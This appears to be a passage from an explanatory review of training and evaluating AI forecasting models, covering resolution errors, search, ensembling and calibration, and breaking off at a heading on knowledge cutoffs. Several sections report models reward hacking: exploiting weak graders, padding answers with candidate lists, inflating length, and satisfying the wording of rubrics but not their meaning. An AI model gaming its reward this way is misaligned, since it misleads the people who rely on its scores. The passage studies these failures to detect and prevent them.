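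Having several agents vote on the outcome helps less if they are copies of one model. The three agents that resolved Bosse and colleagues' questions all ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and two of them shared a prompt. Those two disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third on about 100. None of the three would have canceled any question. All five cancellations came from the tiebreaking agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Opus was also more careful about evidence. When a question asked whether a US government page would list certain grants during a period in late 2025, Gemini looked at the current page and its "last updated" date, whereas Opus, with some prompts, looked up archived copies from the period.

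Careful human checking took 13 minutes per question, so checking 10,000 training questions would take more than a working year. Checking a sample is practical, and it gives an estimate of η that a trainer can use to correct the distortion. With η = 0.03, a model's forecast of 3.9% becomes (0.039 − 0.03)/(1 − 0.06), or about 1%. But this correction assumes that errors are equally common on every question, and they are surely more common on obscure ones.

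### Answers that only satisfy the grader

Grading open-ended questions requires deciding whether answers such as "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" are the same. Chandak and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3-4B, as the grader during training and Llama 4 Scout for the final tests. The two models gave the same grade to about 97% of answers, and a manual check found their grades correct at least 95% of the time.

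A 3% grading error rate matters more when only about a quarter of the answers are right, since the errors could then amount to an eighth of the correct answers. Grading the test with Llama instead of Qwen is better protection than the agreement figure, because an answer that exploits a weakness in Qwen earns a reward in training but gains nothing on the test unless Llama has the same weakness. It would also help to compare the grader's error rate before and after training, because a model that has learned to exploit the grader will cause more errors.

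*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model trained to name the emotions shown in a recording. The reward compared the model's words with the correct labels but did not penalize extra words, so the model learned to write long lists that were likelier to include a match. The remedy was to reduce the reward when the list was longer than the correct one. A forecaster could exploit a matching rule in the same way by answering with two or three candidates for prime minister. Requiring a single short answer, and having the grader reject any answer that contains alternatives, prevents most of this.

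Judges that grade whole responses are easier to exploit. In *RLAR* (2026), models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote outputs 30% longer than models trained partly on fixed rules. Three other models were trained with reward models that overlooked the instructions about answer format. They answered school mathematics problems in the format of a different test and scored zero. A grader that reads a forecaster's explanation would be open to the same kinds of exploitation. The explanation cannot change the recorded outcome, which is a good reason to reward only the probability.

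### Do trained forecasters exploit the rules?

Nobody appears to have shown directly that forecasters trained on outcomes learn to exploit resolution criteria. Mantic's post for Thinking Machines does not discuss the possibility. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that benchmark flaws inflated published results, only that forecasters could have exploited those flaws, perhaps without anyone intending it. The reason to worry is that models in other settings have learned to reward hack, which means earning a reward without doing what its designer wanted.

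*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on a task close to forecasting, in which it reasoned about two research ideas and predicted which would do better. After about 23,000 training steps, the model's reasoning grew very long and its reward collapsed. Its output then shrank to nine tokens (words or pieces of words), and the reward recovered to its earlier level. The paper calls this a clear case of reward hacking, but the model was still predicting about as well as before. The reasoning had not been adding to its reward, so the model dropped it. That is a loss for anyone who wanted the explanation, but it is a different problem from exploiting a rule to score well without forecasting.

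*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines science benchmarks and conjectures that rewarding only the final answer teaches models to guess and then check the guess. A forecaster could do this only if the answer had leaked, because it can't check a guess about an event that hasn't happened.

The closest parallel to a resolution rule is a rubric, a written list of criteria that a judge applies to a model's response. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes "linguistic reward hacking", in which a response satisfies the words of a criterion but not its meaning, and attributes it to ambiguous and incomplete criteria. The parallel is imperfect because a model graded by a rubric writes the text that the judge examines, while a forecaster can't change whether Polymarket calls a raid an invasion and can only learn to predict the ruling. So the risk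 seems real but smaller than in rubric grading, at least while forecasters don't write the questions or vote on the outcomes.

The survey lists consistency across rubrics as one possible diagnostic, which would be simple to adapt. A tester could ask a model about the same event under a strict wording and a loose one, before and after training, and have people judge the same pair. If training improves scores on the strict wordings but forecasts of the event itself stay as bad as they were, the model has learned how questions resolve rather than more about the world.

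### Betting everything on one election

Suppose a benchmark has 20 questions about next year's policies, and all of them resolve Yes if Party A wins an evenly matched election and No if it loses.

| Forecast on all 20 questions | Brier score if A wins | Brier score if A loses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening. A forecaster who honestly says 50% always gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. One who says 100% averages 0.5 but still beats the honest forecaster half the time. Saying 60% also wins half the time, and it raises the average score by only 0.01.

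A leaderboard shows the result of only one election. If ten developers each bet everything on a party picked at random, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of them will be right and top the leaderboard with a perfect score of 0. A developer who can enter two systems can guarantee a perfect score by backing each party with one system. The usual error bars won't reveal the trick, because a margin of error computed from the variation across the 20 questions is zero when every score is 0.

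This is a case of the winner's curse. The winner of a noisy contest was probably lucky as well as good, so the winning score overstates their ability. Paleka and colleagues show that this also happens when the questions are only loosely linked. In their example, a hidden coin toss decides whether each of a series of other coins has a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of landing heads. One forecaster always predicts 2/3, another always predicts 1/3, and an honest one predicts 1/2. With 100 coins, the honest forecaster comes first only about 4% of the time.

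Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who deliberately chose answers to maximize the chance of coming first rather than the accuracy of each one, and avoided forecasts that many competitors were likely to share. It is unclear whether language models do anything similar, because a bet on one election requires consistent answers to related questions, and theirs are often inconsistent. But even without intending to, a model that is overconfident about one party will top the table in the years when that party wins.

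Training with a proper score does not teach a model to gamble on extreme probabilities, because doing so lowers its average reward. But selecting the best of several models does favor such gambles. If a researcher trains twenty versions and keeps the one that did best on last spring's questions, the winner may be one that happened to be overconfident in the right direction.

Something similar can happen among the rollouts of a single question. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting*, a practitioner's account of training a forecaster, warns against making the groups of rollouts too large, because one rollout will then predict 0% and another 100%, and one of the two will score better than every careful forecast in the group. It reports that this is a big problem for small models and less of one for large models. It suggests training on questions such as when something will happen, where the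 model must spread its probability over many dates and has no easy extreme to pick.

For leaderboards, Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods and moving the forecast date each time, so that any one election's outcome is unknown in only one period. Changing only the resolution dates would not be enough. They also point to finance, where investors judge a fund by its risk as well as its return. Grouping questions by the event they depend on, and computing the margin of error from the groups, would make the 20 questions above count as one.

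### Copying the crowd

A forecaster can also score well by copying other people's forecasts. The human crowd scored far better than the best model without search on the test questions of Halawi and colleagues, so a program that looked up the crowd forecast and repeated it would have beaten that model.

The lookup is often easy. Paleka and colleagues cite a Manifold question on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasons since May 2023, so their forecasts could reach a model through its training data as well as through search. Comparing a model that has seen them with the market is circular. ForecastBench compares systems with crowd forecasts, so a system that retrieves the current market price matches them automatically. The live tests have since let researchers measure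 such copying.

It is fine for a model to consult a market. Human forecasters do it too, and a user who wants the best probability should welcome it. But the resulting score doesn't show that the model can handle questions that have no market, where a model would be most useful.

*We should be scaling RL on forecasting* comes closest to direct evidence that training encourages this. A model trained on the prices of heavily traded markets improved quickly on such questions, but the improvement carried over poorly to other kinds. The post hypothesizes that popular questions attract a lot of online commentary, so the model learned to find a good forecast instead of working one out. It gives no figures comparing the two kinds of question and doesn't report how often the model found a forecast. Heavily traded markets also cover a narrow range of topics, which could explain the poor transfer too.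 Checking the model's searches for copied probabilities would settle whether it was finding forecasts.

Paleka and colleagues propose giving every system the market price and scoring its edge, the amount by which it beats the price. If the price is 70% and the event happens, the market's Brier score is 0.09. A model that copied the price has an edge of 0, and a model that said 80% has an edge of 0.05. This works well for evaluation, but under GRPO, rewarding edge has the same effect as rewarding the Brier score alone, because the market's score is the same for every rollout on a question and GRPO subtracts the group's average. To stop a model from learning to copy, a trainer has to remove forecasts from the articles the model reads, or train it on questions that nobody has bet on.

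## How much does searching for evidence help?

A model whose training data ends in mid-2025 has no information about a war that began in February 2026, however well it has learned to state probabilities. Most forecasting systems therefore first gather evidence published on or before the forecast date, then give it to a model along with the question to produce a forecast.

For OpenForecaster, Chandak and colleagues split about a million articles from 60 news sources into passages of 512 tokens. An embedding model, which represents texts on similar subjects as similar lists of numbers, picked the passages closest to each question, and the forecaster read them in its prompt. To guard against leakage, they used only articles published at least a month before the question resolved.

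Even with that gap, the passages raised accuracy by 9 to 18 percentage points across models of different sizes and from different developers. Later news would probably have helped more. The gain levelled off after five passages, but this may be due more to the search method than to the news. The system searches only once, using the question, so extra passages may repeat the first few. A person would read a few articles, notice a name or a date, and search for that next.

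### Letting the model search

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment in which models do their own research. It replays 1,568 resolved Polymarket events, each on a fixed series of past dates. An event with n usable days gets about √n forecast dates, limited to between 3 and 10 so that long-running events don't dominate. On each date, a model can search 18.8 million news articles, read them in full and run Python code. The environment blocks articles with later dates, hides the outcome and the market price, and scores each forecast immediately. Researchers can therefore replay the same date with a newer model, or many times in training.

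Ye and colleagues tested 12 models on 230 events from March through May 2026, with and without the tools. The tools improved every model's Brier score. The table shows some of the scores, summed over outcomes (lower is better).

| Forecaster | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.650 | 0.554 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.698 | 0.564 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.725 | 0.589 |
| GLM-5 | 0.731 | 0.625 |
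| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.805 | 0.655 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.896 | 0.699 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Market price | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The gains range from 0.096 to 0.197 and are largest for the models that did worst without tools. Without tools, four of the 12 models scored worse than a forecaster who gives every outcome the same probability, which suggests they were overconfident. The gain for gpt-oss-120b is partly an artifact of how Ye and colleagues scored unusable forecasts, which made up almost a fifth of its forecasts with tools. They scored these as equal probabilities, which beat the model's forecasts without tools.

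The choice of questions also favors the tools. Ye and colleagues kept only events that the news archive covers well enough for an informed forecast, and preferred dates with a lot of news or a large change in the market price. The tools would probably help less on an obscure question in a quiet week.

Even with tools, the models fell well short of the market, and the gap grew as events unfolded. From the first third of an event's forecast dates to the last third, the models' average score stayed near 0.769 without tools and improved from 0.670 to 0.606 with them, while the market's improved from 0.597 to 0.438. The gap may have grown partly because traders had information that the archive lacks, such as reports in other languages.

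Across the 12 models, the number of searches was only loosely correlated with improvement over an event (0.31). The correlation with improvement was 0.74 for a measure of how much newly dated evidence each model wrote down in its notes. Twelve models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but a model gains little from running many searches if it misses the important article.

### The information gap and the reporting gap

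A forecaster can fall short because it did not find the evidence or because it misjudged what it found. In *ALPHABET*, Ye and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the one behind Forecast-Dojo, turned this distinction into a formula. For a yes/no question, let

- q be the best possible forecast from everything in the archive on the forecast date,
- h be the best possible forecast from the articles the model found,
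- p be the forecast the model states.

The expected loss from not forecasting q is then

average of (q − h)² + average of (h − p)²

The first term, the information gap, is the difference between what the model could have found and what it found. The second, the reporting gap, is the difference between the forecast supported by the evidence it found and the forecast it gave.

Suppose a model finds articles that support a 60% chance of a strike. An article it missed would have raised the chance to 80% in half of such cases and lowered it to 40% in the other half. The information gap is 0.2² = 0.04. If the model forecasts 70%, the reporting gap is 0.1² = 0.01, and the total is 0.05. This equals the average squared difference between 70% and the two full-evidence forecasts, (0.1² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.05.

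The two terms add up because h is the average of q over all the cases in which the model would have found the same articles, so the errors from missing evidence cancel in the cross term. The formula fails if an article gives away the outcome, because the model can then do better than q.

A proper score rewards a smaller total of the two gaps, so in principle one outcome can train both searching and reporting. But you can't tell from the reward which gap shrank, and a model's score can rise even if its searching gets worse, as long as its reporting improves enough.

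### Training the whole process

ALPHABET trains one model to search, read and forecast in Forecast-Dojo. The starting model, GLM-4.5-Air, researched 1,028 training events on three to ten dates each, with an average of just under four. On each date it could make up to 200 tool calls before giving probabilities. The reward was the negative Brier score plus a penalty for badly formatted output. The update covered everything the model wrote, including its search queries, but not the articles it received. It did not divide by the group's standard deviation. A 120-step run took about 62 hours on 136 Nvidia H200 GPUs.

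They tested the model on the same 230 Forecast-Dojo events and on 343 questions from FutureX.

| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo Brier score | Forecast-Dojo accuracy | FutureX Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 | 41.6% | 0.612 |
| GLM-4.5-Air with BLF | 0.671 | 45.8% | 0.592 |
| ALPHABET, one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% | 0.540 |
| ALPHABET, several dates and a notebook | 0.630 | 49.3% | 0.545 |
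| ALPHABET, several dates | 0.626 | 50.5% | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.624 | 50.0% | 0.497 |

On Forecast-Dojo, training closed about 45% of the gap between the untrained model and the market's score of 0.498. The 95% intervals of the untrained and trained models don't overlap, but as in the normalization tests, those intervals don't account for variation between training runs. The trained model roughly matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Forecast-Dojo but did worse on FutureX.

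BLF, a method by Kevin Murphy, achieved more than half of the Forecast-Dojo gain without any training. It has the model write down its current probabilities and evidence and revise them as it researches. The comparison somewhat favors BLF, because Ye and colleagues scored the average of its four forecasts for each question but scored the other models' forecasts individually.

### Swapping the evidence

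To find out which gap had shrunk, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the untrained and trained models had found for the same questions. They then had four models without tools forecast from each collection alone. Two of the four, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had no connection with the training.

| Model reading the evidence | No articles | Articles found by the untrained model | Articles found by the trained model |
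|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained with ALPHABET | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

All four readers scored better with the trained model's articles than with the untrained model's, by 0.011 to 0.016. The improvement is statistically significant for each reader, so training did improve the model's searching, and the articles it found helped other models too. But the improvement is small compared with the 0.10 to 0.12 that readers gained from having the untrained model's articles rather than none.

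Better reporting contributed more. When both versions of GLM-4.5-Air read the same articles, the trained version scored 0.058 to 0.060 better. It also scored 0.035 better when neither version had articles, so more than half of the reporting gain did not depend on reading evidence. Some of that gain probably came from reduced overconfidence, since the untrained model without articles scored worse than it would have by assigning equal probabilities.

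The swap accounts for about 0.074 of the full 0.105 improvement. One possible reason for the difference is that the readers could not run calculations. Another is that an unusable forecast counted as equal probabilities in the swap but received the worst possible score in the main test.

### One event, several forecast dates

Forecasting the same event on several dates gives a model more practice without requiring more events. This works with a proper scoring rule because the best forecast on each date is the event's probability given the evidence available then, even though every forecast is scored against the same outcome. For example, a model might correctly forecast 30% in January and 80% in March.

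To measure the benefit, Ye and colleagues trained another version on the same 1,028 events with a single date for each, spread evenly over early, middle and late stages. It scored 0.668 on Forecast-Dojo, compared with 0.626 for training on several dates. The advantage was largest, at 0.072, for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed, and fell to 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

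The version trained on several dates had 3,965 different tasks and the other had 1,028, so variety alone could explain part of the gain. The comparison therefore doesn't show that repeated dates are better than new events. Testing that would require training on 3,965 separate events, which might do even better because it would also supply almost four times as many independent outcomes. Repeated dates are useful mainly because suitable events are scarce.

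Ye and colleagues also trained a version that carried a notebook from one date to the next, containing its current probabilities, evidence and open questions. It scored 0.630, slightly worse than the 0.626 without a notebook, and each training step took 2.3 times as long. They suggest that the reward explains the worse score. Each forecast was rewarded only for its own date, so a useful note written in January got no credit for a better forecast in March.

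Notebooks didn't reliably improve untrained models' forecasts either. In the Forecast-Dojo tests, they improved the Brier scores of six of the 12 models and worsened those of the other six. They did save money, with a median saving of 24% for the five proprietary models. GPT-5.5, for example, cost $3.90 per forecast with a notebook and $5.85 without one. The savings were largest when little had happened since the previous date, presumably because the model didn't have to repeat its research.

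### Learning by imitation

A model can also learn to research by copying a stronger one. Ye and colleagues recorded Qwen3-235B researching Forecast-Dojo's training events and fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-30B on the transcripts. Qwen3-30B then made 3.7 tool calls per forecast, up from 1.4, and its Brier score on the test events fell from 0.924 to 0.749.

That is a large improvement on a very poor start. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771. On yes/no questions, the fine-tuned model scored 0.539, slightly worse than the 0.50 from always answering 50%. The experiment shows that the recorded research can be used for training, but the resulting model forecasts poorly.

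### A lead of 0.002

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, October 2026) also let the model search during training. It used 2,113 resolved yes/no questions from Polymarket to train Qwen3.5-35B, which activates 3 billion of its 35 billion weights at a time. The model could make up to three web searches per question, read pages, and look up financial data and old versions of Wikipedia articles. It could not see the market price. The reward was one minus the Brier score, and training used GRPO with eight rollouts per question.

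On 265 later questions, the trained model had a Brier score (yes/no version) of 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. Afifi and colleagues present this as beating frontier performance at about 5% of the cost, roughly one cent per question instead of 24.

The lead over Opus is far too small to distinguish from chance. If the two models' scores on a single question typically differ by 0.15, the average difference over 265 questions has a standard error of about 0.009, more than four times the lead. Detecting a true difference of 0.002 would take over 20,000 questions. The trained model's leads over Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Gemini models, 0.019 to 0.032, are more likely to be real. Claude Opus 4.5 was also no longer at the frontier, since Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 in May.

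More seriously, every model in the comparison scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. The questions were hard, because Afifi and colleagues kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90%, but the market still scored 0.189 on them. On the 104 questions with prices between 30% and 70%, the trained model's lead over Opus grew to 0.007 (0.274 against 0.281), but the market scored 0.232.

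One published example shows how little evidence the models had. The question was whether President Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30, and the forecast date was June 11, 2026. The trained model first searched for Trump's old Iran policy and lowered its estimate to 8%. Its last search found an April Al Jazeera article about a nuclear deal under negotiation, and it raised its estimate to 75%. After citing the requirement that Trump attend in person, it submitted 20%. In a separate run, Opus got no results from two of its three searches and submitted 35%. The market was at 11%, and the question resolved No. The trained model's score was 0.08 better than Opus's on this question, and seven such questions would account for its entire lead.

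Training reduced the model's search attempts from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, which Afifi and colleagues interpret as learning when not to search. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it submitted a forecast almost every time, compared with 79% of the time before training. But when they trained a version with search switched off, its calibration error fell by a larger share, from 0.170 to 0.103. Most of the calibration gain therefore doesn't seem to come from better searching, which agrees with ALPHABET's evidence swap. Research may still make training more effective in other ways, since Mantic's model gained less from training without it.

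### Does the choice of search engine matter?

Live tests show the value of search less clearly. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran eleven bots that all used DeepSeek-R1 to forecast but gathered evidence differently, and one of them did no research. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the bot using Perplexity's Sonar Pro came first with an average score of 3.47 points per question and a 95% interval from −2.04 to 8.99. The bot using AskNews, a news search service, scored 3.23. Only three bots had intervals entirely below the AskNews bot's interval, and the bot that did no research was not one of them.

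So live evidence from one model doesn't clearly show that search helps. However, checking whether intervals overlap can miss a real difference. All the bots answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question would remove much of the noise. Alternatively, leaked information may inflate the gains from search in backtests.

In contrast, a second live result suggests that search helps a lot. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that removing search from the system of Alur and colleagues made its Brier score 3.6 times worse. The full system scored 0.1002 on 64 live market questions, so if the comparison used the same questions, the score without search was about 0.36, far worse than always answering 50%. Without news, the system was probably confident about things that had already changed. Search may also have let the full system find market prices or commentary on them.

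Metaculus has found no consistent winner among search providers. AskNews looked better than Perplexity and Exa when Wilson and Bash compared them in early 2025, but its lead was uncertain, and the best provider changed from season to season. The evidence for using several providers has weakened. In a survey of 39 bot makers after the fall 2025 tournament, the number of research sources correlated with the bot's score at 0.42. In the spring 2026 survey of 42 bot makers, reported in *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, the correlation was 0.19 and not statistically significant. The fall winners had also made about four times as many model calls per question as the other bots, so extra sources may have been a sign of a more thorough system.

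## What does combining forecasts add?

The winners of Metaculus's fall 2025 tournament used some of their extra model calls to forecast each question several times. About 86% of the winners combined several forecasts into one, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (Metaculus, 2026). Combining helps because forecasters make different mistakes, and mistakes in opposite directions cancel.

Suppose the evidence supports a 60% chance that a bill will pass, and two forecasters are each equally likely to say 40% or 80%.

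| Forecast | Stated probability | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 60% | 0.24 |
| One forecaster alone | 40% or 80% | 0.28 |
| Average of two, independent errors | 60% half the time, otherwise 40% or 80% | 0.26 |
| Average of two, identical errors | 40% or 80% | 0.28 |

Averaging two forecasts halves the penalty for error if their errors are independent, and averaging ten cuts it to a tenth. Averaging doesn't help if the errors are identical, and real forecasters are somewhere in between. If their errors have a correlation of r, averaging n forecasts multiplies the penalty by r + (1 − r)/n. At a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters remove 45% of the penalty, and a thousand would remove only 50%.

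The gain from averaging two forecasts can also be calculated exactly without knowing the true chance. Whatever the outcome, the Brier score of the averaged forecast is lower than the average of the two forecasts' scores by a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts. Averaging forecasts of 40% and 80% therefore improves the score by 0.04, while averaging two equal forecasts gains nothing. An averaged forecast never scores worse than its members do on average, but it can easily score worse than the best of them.

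### Asking the same model again

The AIA Forecaster, which Alur and colleagues built at the investment firm Bridgewater, combines forecasts from ten agents running OpenAI's o3. Each agent researches the question independently and chooses each search based on what it has already found. A supervisor agent then investigates the points where they disagree, and a fixed formula pushes the probability away from 50%. The scores below are for 498 ForecastBench questions.

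| Version of the system | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of ten forecasts, no search | 0.1230 |
| One forecast, with search | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten forecasts, with search | 0.1140 |
| Ten forecasts and the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Full system | 0.1076 |

Searching helped most when the agents controlled it. When the model wrote three queries in advance and received the results, it scored 0.1174 with one search provider and 0.1217 with another, barely better than without search.

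On a different set of questions, averaging five forecasts gave most of the gain, and averaging 15 added a little more. The mean, the median and a mean without the highest and lowest forecasts all scored within 0.0004 of one another, so the choice of method hardly mattered. By the formula above, a gain of about 0.004 means two runs on the same question typically differed by around 10 percentage points.

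Combining forecasts helps less when the runs read the same text. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues had the untrained Qwen3-32B make seven forecasts per question from the same information. The median of the seven was only slightly better than a single forecast on Metaculus questions and slightly worse on generated questions (0.248 against 0.243), and calibration got worse on both sets. Repeated sampling can remove the random part of a model's error, but the median will still be overconfident if the model is overconfident every time.

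### Adding different models

Different models should share fewer errors than copies of one model. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), by Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, was an early test of this idea. It combined different language models' answers to the same questions and claimed that the results rivaled those of human crowds. Alur and colleagues noted in 2025 that research on language model forecasters still rarely combined different models.

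Mantic tested the idea with newer models in its post for Thinking Machines. The best mix it found of five forecasts per question had two from its trained gpt-oss-120b (40% of the weight) and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 (20% each). The trained model was about as accurate as the best of the others, but its forecasts resembled theirs less.

Mantic then removed one model at a time and searched for the best mix of the rest. Removing Grok 4 worsened the forecasts most, followed by removing the trained model. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did little or no harm, because the two made similar forecasts. In mixes of only three models, the trained model received 56% of the weight when combined with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 48% when combined with Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

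These weights probably make the mix look better than it is. Mantic doesn't mention using separate questions to choose the weights, so it seems to have picked the mix on the same Metaculus questions it used for scoring. With eight candidate models, for example, there are 792 possible mixes of five forecasts, and the best-scoring mix will lead partly by luck.

The trained model's share is also doubtful because its training questions covered the test period. Any knowledge of the tested events would make its forecasts both accurate and different from the other models', and forecasts with both qualities get a large weight.

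There is some independent support for including Grok. According to Metaculus, the best open-source bot in its spring 2026 tournament, which came 11th, also included Grok because its forecasts correlated weakly with those of other models. But Metaculus's survey of that tournament's bot makers, *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, found no benefit from combining several models. Doing so had a correlation of −0.10 with a bot's score, and combining forecasts in any way had a correlation of −0.19, neither of which was statistically significant. With about 40 bots that differed in many other ways, the survey could easily miss a gain as small as those Alur and colleagues measured.

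### When more forecasters make it worse

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against a team of professional forecasters in that summer's tournament, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for what happened to the professionals', so zero would mean that they did equally well. The ten bots' probability was about 0.3% lower than the professionals' in relative terms, and the full team's was about 11% lower.

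Metaculus had seen the same pattern in spring, when it tried many team sizes. The top bot alone scored −4.51. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and the differences between them were too small to distinguish from noise. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten, then leveled off at about 50 bots.

Those teams used the median forecast on yes/no questions. The decline suggests that weak bots share errors, perhaps because they rely on the same older models or miss the same news, and that they determine the median once they outnumber the good bots. If their errors were random around the right answer, the median of 274 bots would be excellent.

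In spring, Metaculus picked each team's bots by their scores on questions the professionals did not answer, so luck on the shared questions did not help a bot get onto a team. This makes the team-size result more trustworthy than Mantic's weights. It also shows that, to combine forecasts well, a builder needs a record of past performance that identifies the good forecasters.

### Letting a model judge the others

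A reader who sees that nine of ten forecasts missed an important article can do better than averaging them. Halawi and colleagues proposed giving a model all the forecasts and their reasoning and asking it for a final answer. When Alur and colleagues tried this with ten forecasts, it scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average's 0.1140. The model gave too much weight to outlying forecasts. Asking it to choose the best of the ten did even worse, scoring 0.1191, about the same as picking one at random.

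The supervisor in the AIA Forecaster has a narrower job. It lists the points on which the agents disagree, such as how often similar events have happened, and searches for evidence on them. It then proposes a new forecast and rates its confidence that the change is in the right direction. The system uses the new forecast only if that confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the average. With the supervisor, the system scored 0.1125, which improved on the average by 0.0015, about a third of the gain from averaging.

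Another popular approach gives copies of a model different personas and combines their forecasts. Metaculus's review found little support for it. Two small Metaculus experiments showed little or no improvement, and one of the fall 2025 winners called using several personas a mistake, adding that the model making the final forecast was bad at being critical.

### Pushing the average outward

Averaged forecasts tend to be too cautious. Suppose two forecasters start from 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds, 7 to 3 and 7 to 3, to get 49 to 9, or about 84%. If both forecasters had found the same evidence, 70% would be correct. So an average can need correcting even when the model has learned to report its true belief.

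Language models also hedge their forecasts. Alur and colleagues report that a model may forecast 60% when the true chance is about 85%, or give a certain outcome only 95% on the grounds that "unexpected things might happen". They suspect that training on human feedback causes this, and found that changing the prompt did little to fix it.

Their remedy is Platt scaling, which in its simplest form raises the odds to a fixed power:

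new odds = (old odds)^d

With d = √3, or about 1.73, a forecast of 60% becomes 67%, 85% becomes 95%, and 50% stays the same. In the example with two forecasters, the right power is 2 if their evidence is entirely separate and 1 if it is the same. Alur and colleagues took √3 from earlier theoretical work instead of fitting it to ForecastBench, so their result avoids the kind of selection that makes Mantic's mix look better than it is.

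The correction improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, more than averaging or the supervisor did. Alur and colleagues describe 0.1076 as the score for the corrected plain average, but they also report it for the full system, which includes the supervisor. If both are accurate, the supervisor doesn't improve the score once the forecasts are corrected.

Raising the odds to a power above 1 makes a forecast worse if it is on the wrong side of 50%, so the correction helps only forecasters who are already fairly good. The best power also varies between sets of questions. When Alur and colleagues fitted the power to the older questions from Halawi and colleagues, the score was 0.1104.

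Metaculus found a larger gain from applying Platt scaling to bots' forecasts in two quarterly tournaments, which improved the Brier score on yes/no questions by 0.016. In spring 2026, however, bots that moved their forecasts away from 50% scored somewhat worse than the others. The correlation was −0.30, which just missed the usual threshold for significance even before Metaculus adjusted for testing 33 features. Newer models may hedge less, in which case the old correction makes them overconfident.

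Many bot makers do the reverse and cap their forecasts, for example by never going above 97%. A cap limits the loss when a bot misreads a question, because the log score heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Capping was the feature that best separated the stronger from the weaker winners in fall 2025, with a correlation of 0.48, but the correlation was −0.03 in spring.

### Matching superforecasters and mixing with the market

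With every step in place, the AIA Forecaster scored about as well as the superforecasters' median on ForecastBench.

| Question set | Questions | AIA Forecaster | Superforecasters | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 ForecastBench questions | 498 | 0.1076 | 0.1110 | – |
| Updated ForecastBench questions | 602 | 0.1099 | 0.1152 | – |
| July questions taken from prediction markets | 76 | 0.0753 | 0.0740 | 0.0965 |
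| Liquid markets, April–May 2025 | 1,610 | 0.1258 | – | 0.1106 |

None of the differences from the superforecasters is statistically significant. Alur and colleagues also applied Platt scaling to the superforecasters' forecasts to make the comparison fair, and the AIA Forecaster still scored better. These are all backtests, but Metaculus, in its review, considers this study the most careful of those that claim parity.

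On the 76 market questions, the system scored 0.075 when its prompt included the market price, close to the superforecasters' 0.074, and 0.085 when it didn't. The price helped about as much when the model couldn't search, improving its score from 0.116 to 0.103, but the model would have done better by repeating the price, which scored 0.096.

The liquid markets were a harder test. Alur and colleagues used 322 markets on politics, economics and technology, excluding sports and weather, and collected forecasts for each market on five dates. The market price beat the AIA Forecaster by 0.015, but that lead is only borderline significant. Each market's five forecasts share one outcome, so the test has far fewer than 1,610 independent results.

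Combining the market's forecasts with the AIA Forecaster's did better than using either alone. Alur and colleagues fitted the weights that minimized the Brier score, 67% for the market and 33% for the AIA Forecaster. If the market's forecast is 70% and the system's is 40%, the combined forecast is about 60%. The combination scored 0.106, compared with 0.111 for the market alone. This gain is more credible than one found by searching hundreds of combinations, because the researchers scored each question with weights fitted to the others, and a single adjustable weight leaves little room for overfitting.

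A forecaster that is less accurate than the market can still improve the market's forecast when the two are combined, because their errors differ. Judging from the scores, the system and the market typically disagreed by about 20 percentage points, roughly twice the difference between two runs of the same model on ForecastBench. On the 76 easier market questions, adding the market price a second time made the forecasts slightly worse (0.079 instead of 0.075), probably because the model had already taken it into account.

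## How does the future get into a model's weights?

The AIA Forecaster matched the superforecasters on questions from July 2024 while running on o3, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The comparison is fair only if nothing from the months in between reached o3's weights. Outcome-based training has the same requirement, because a model that has memorized how an event turned out gets a high reward without forecasting.

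### What a knowledge cutoff promises

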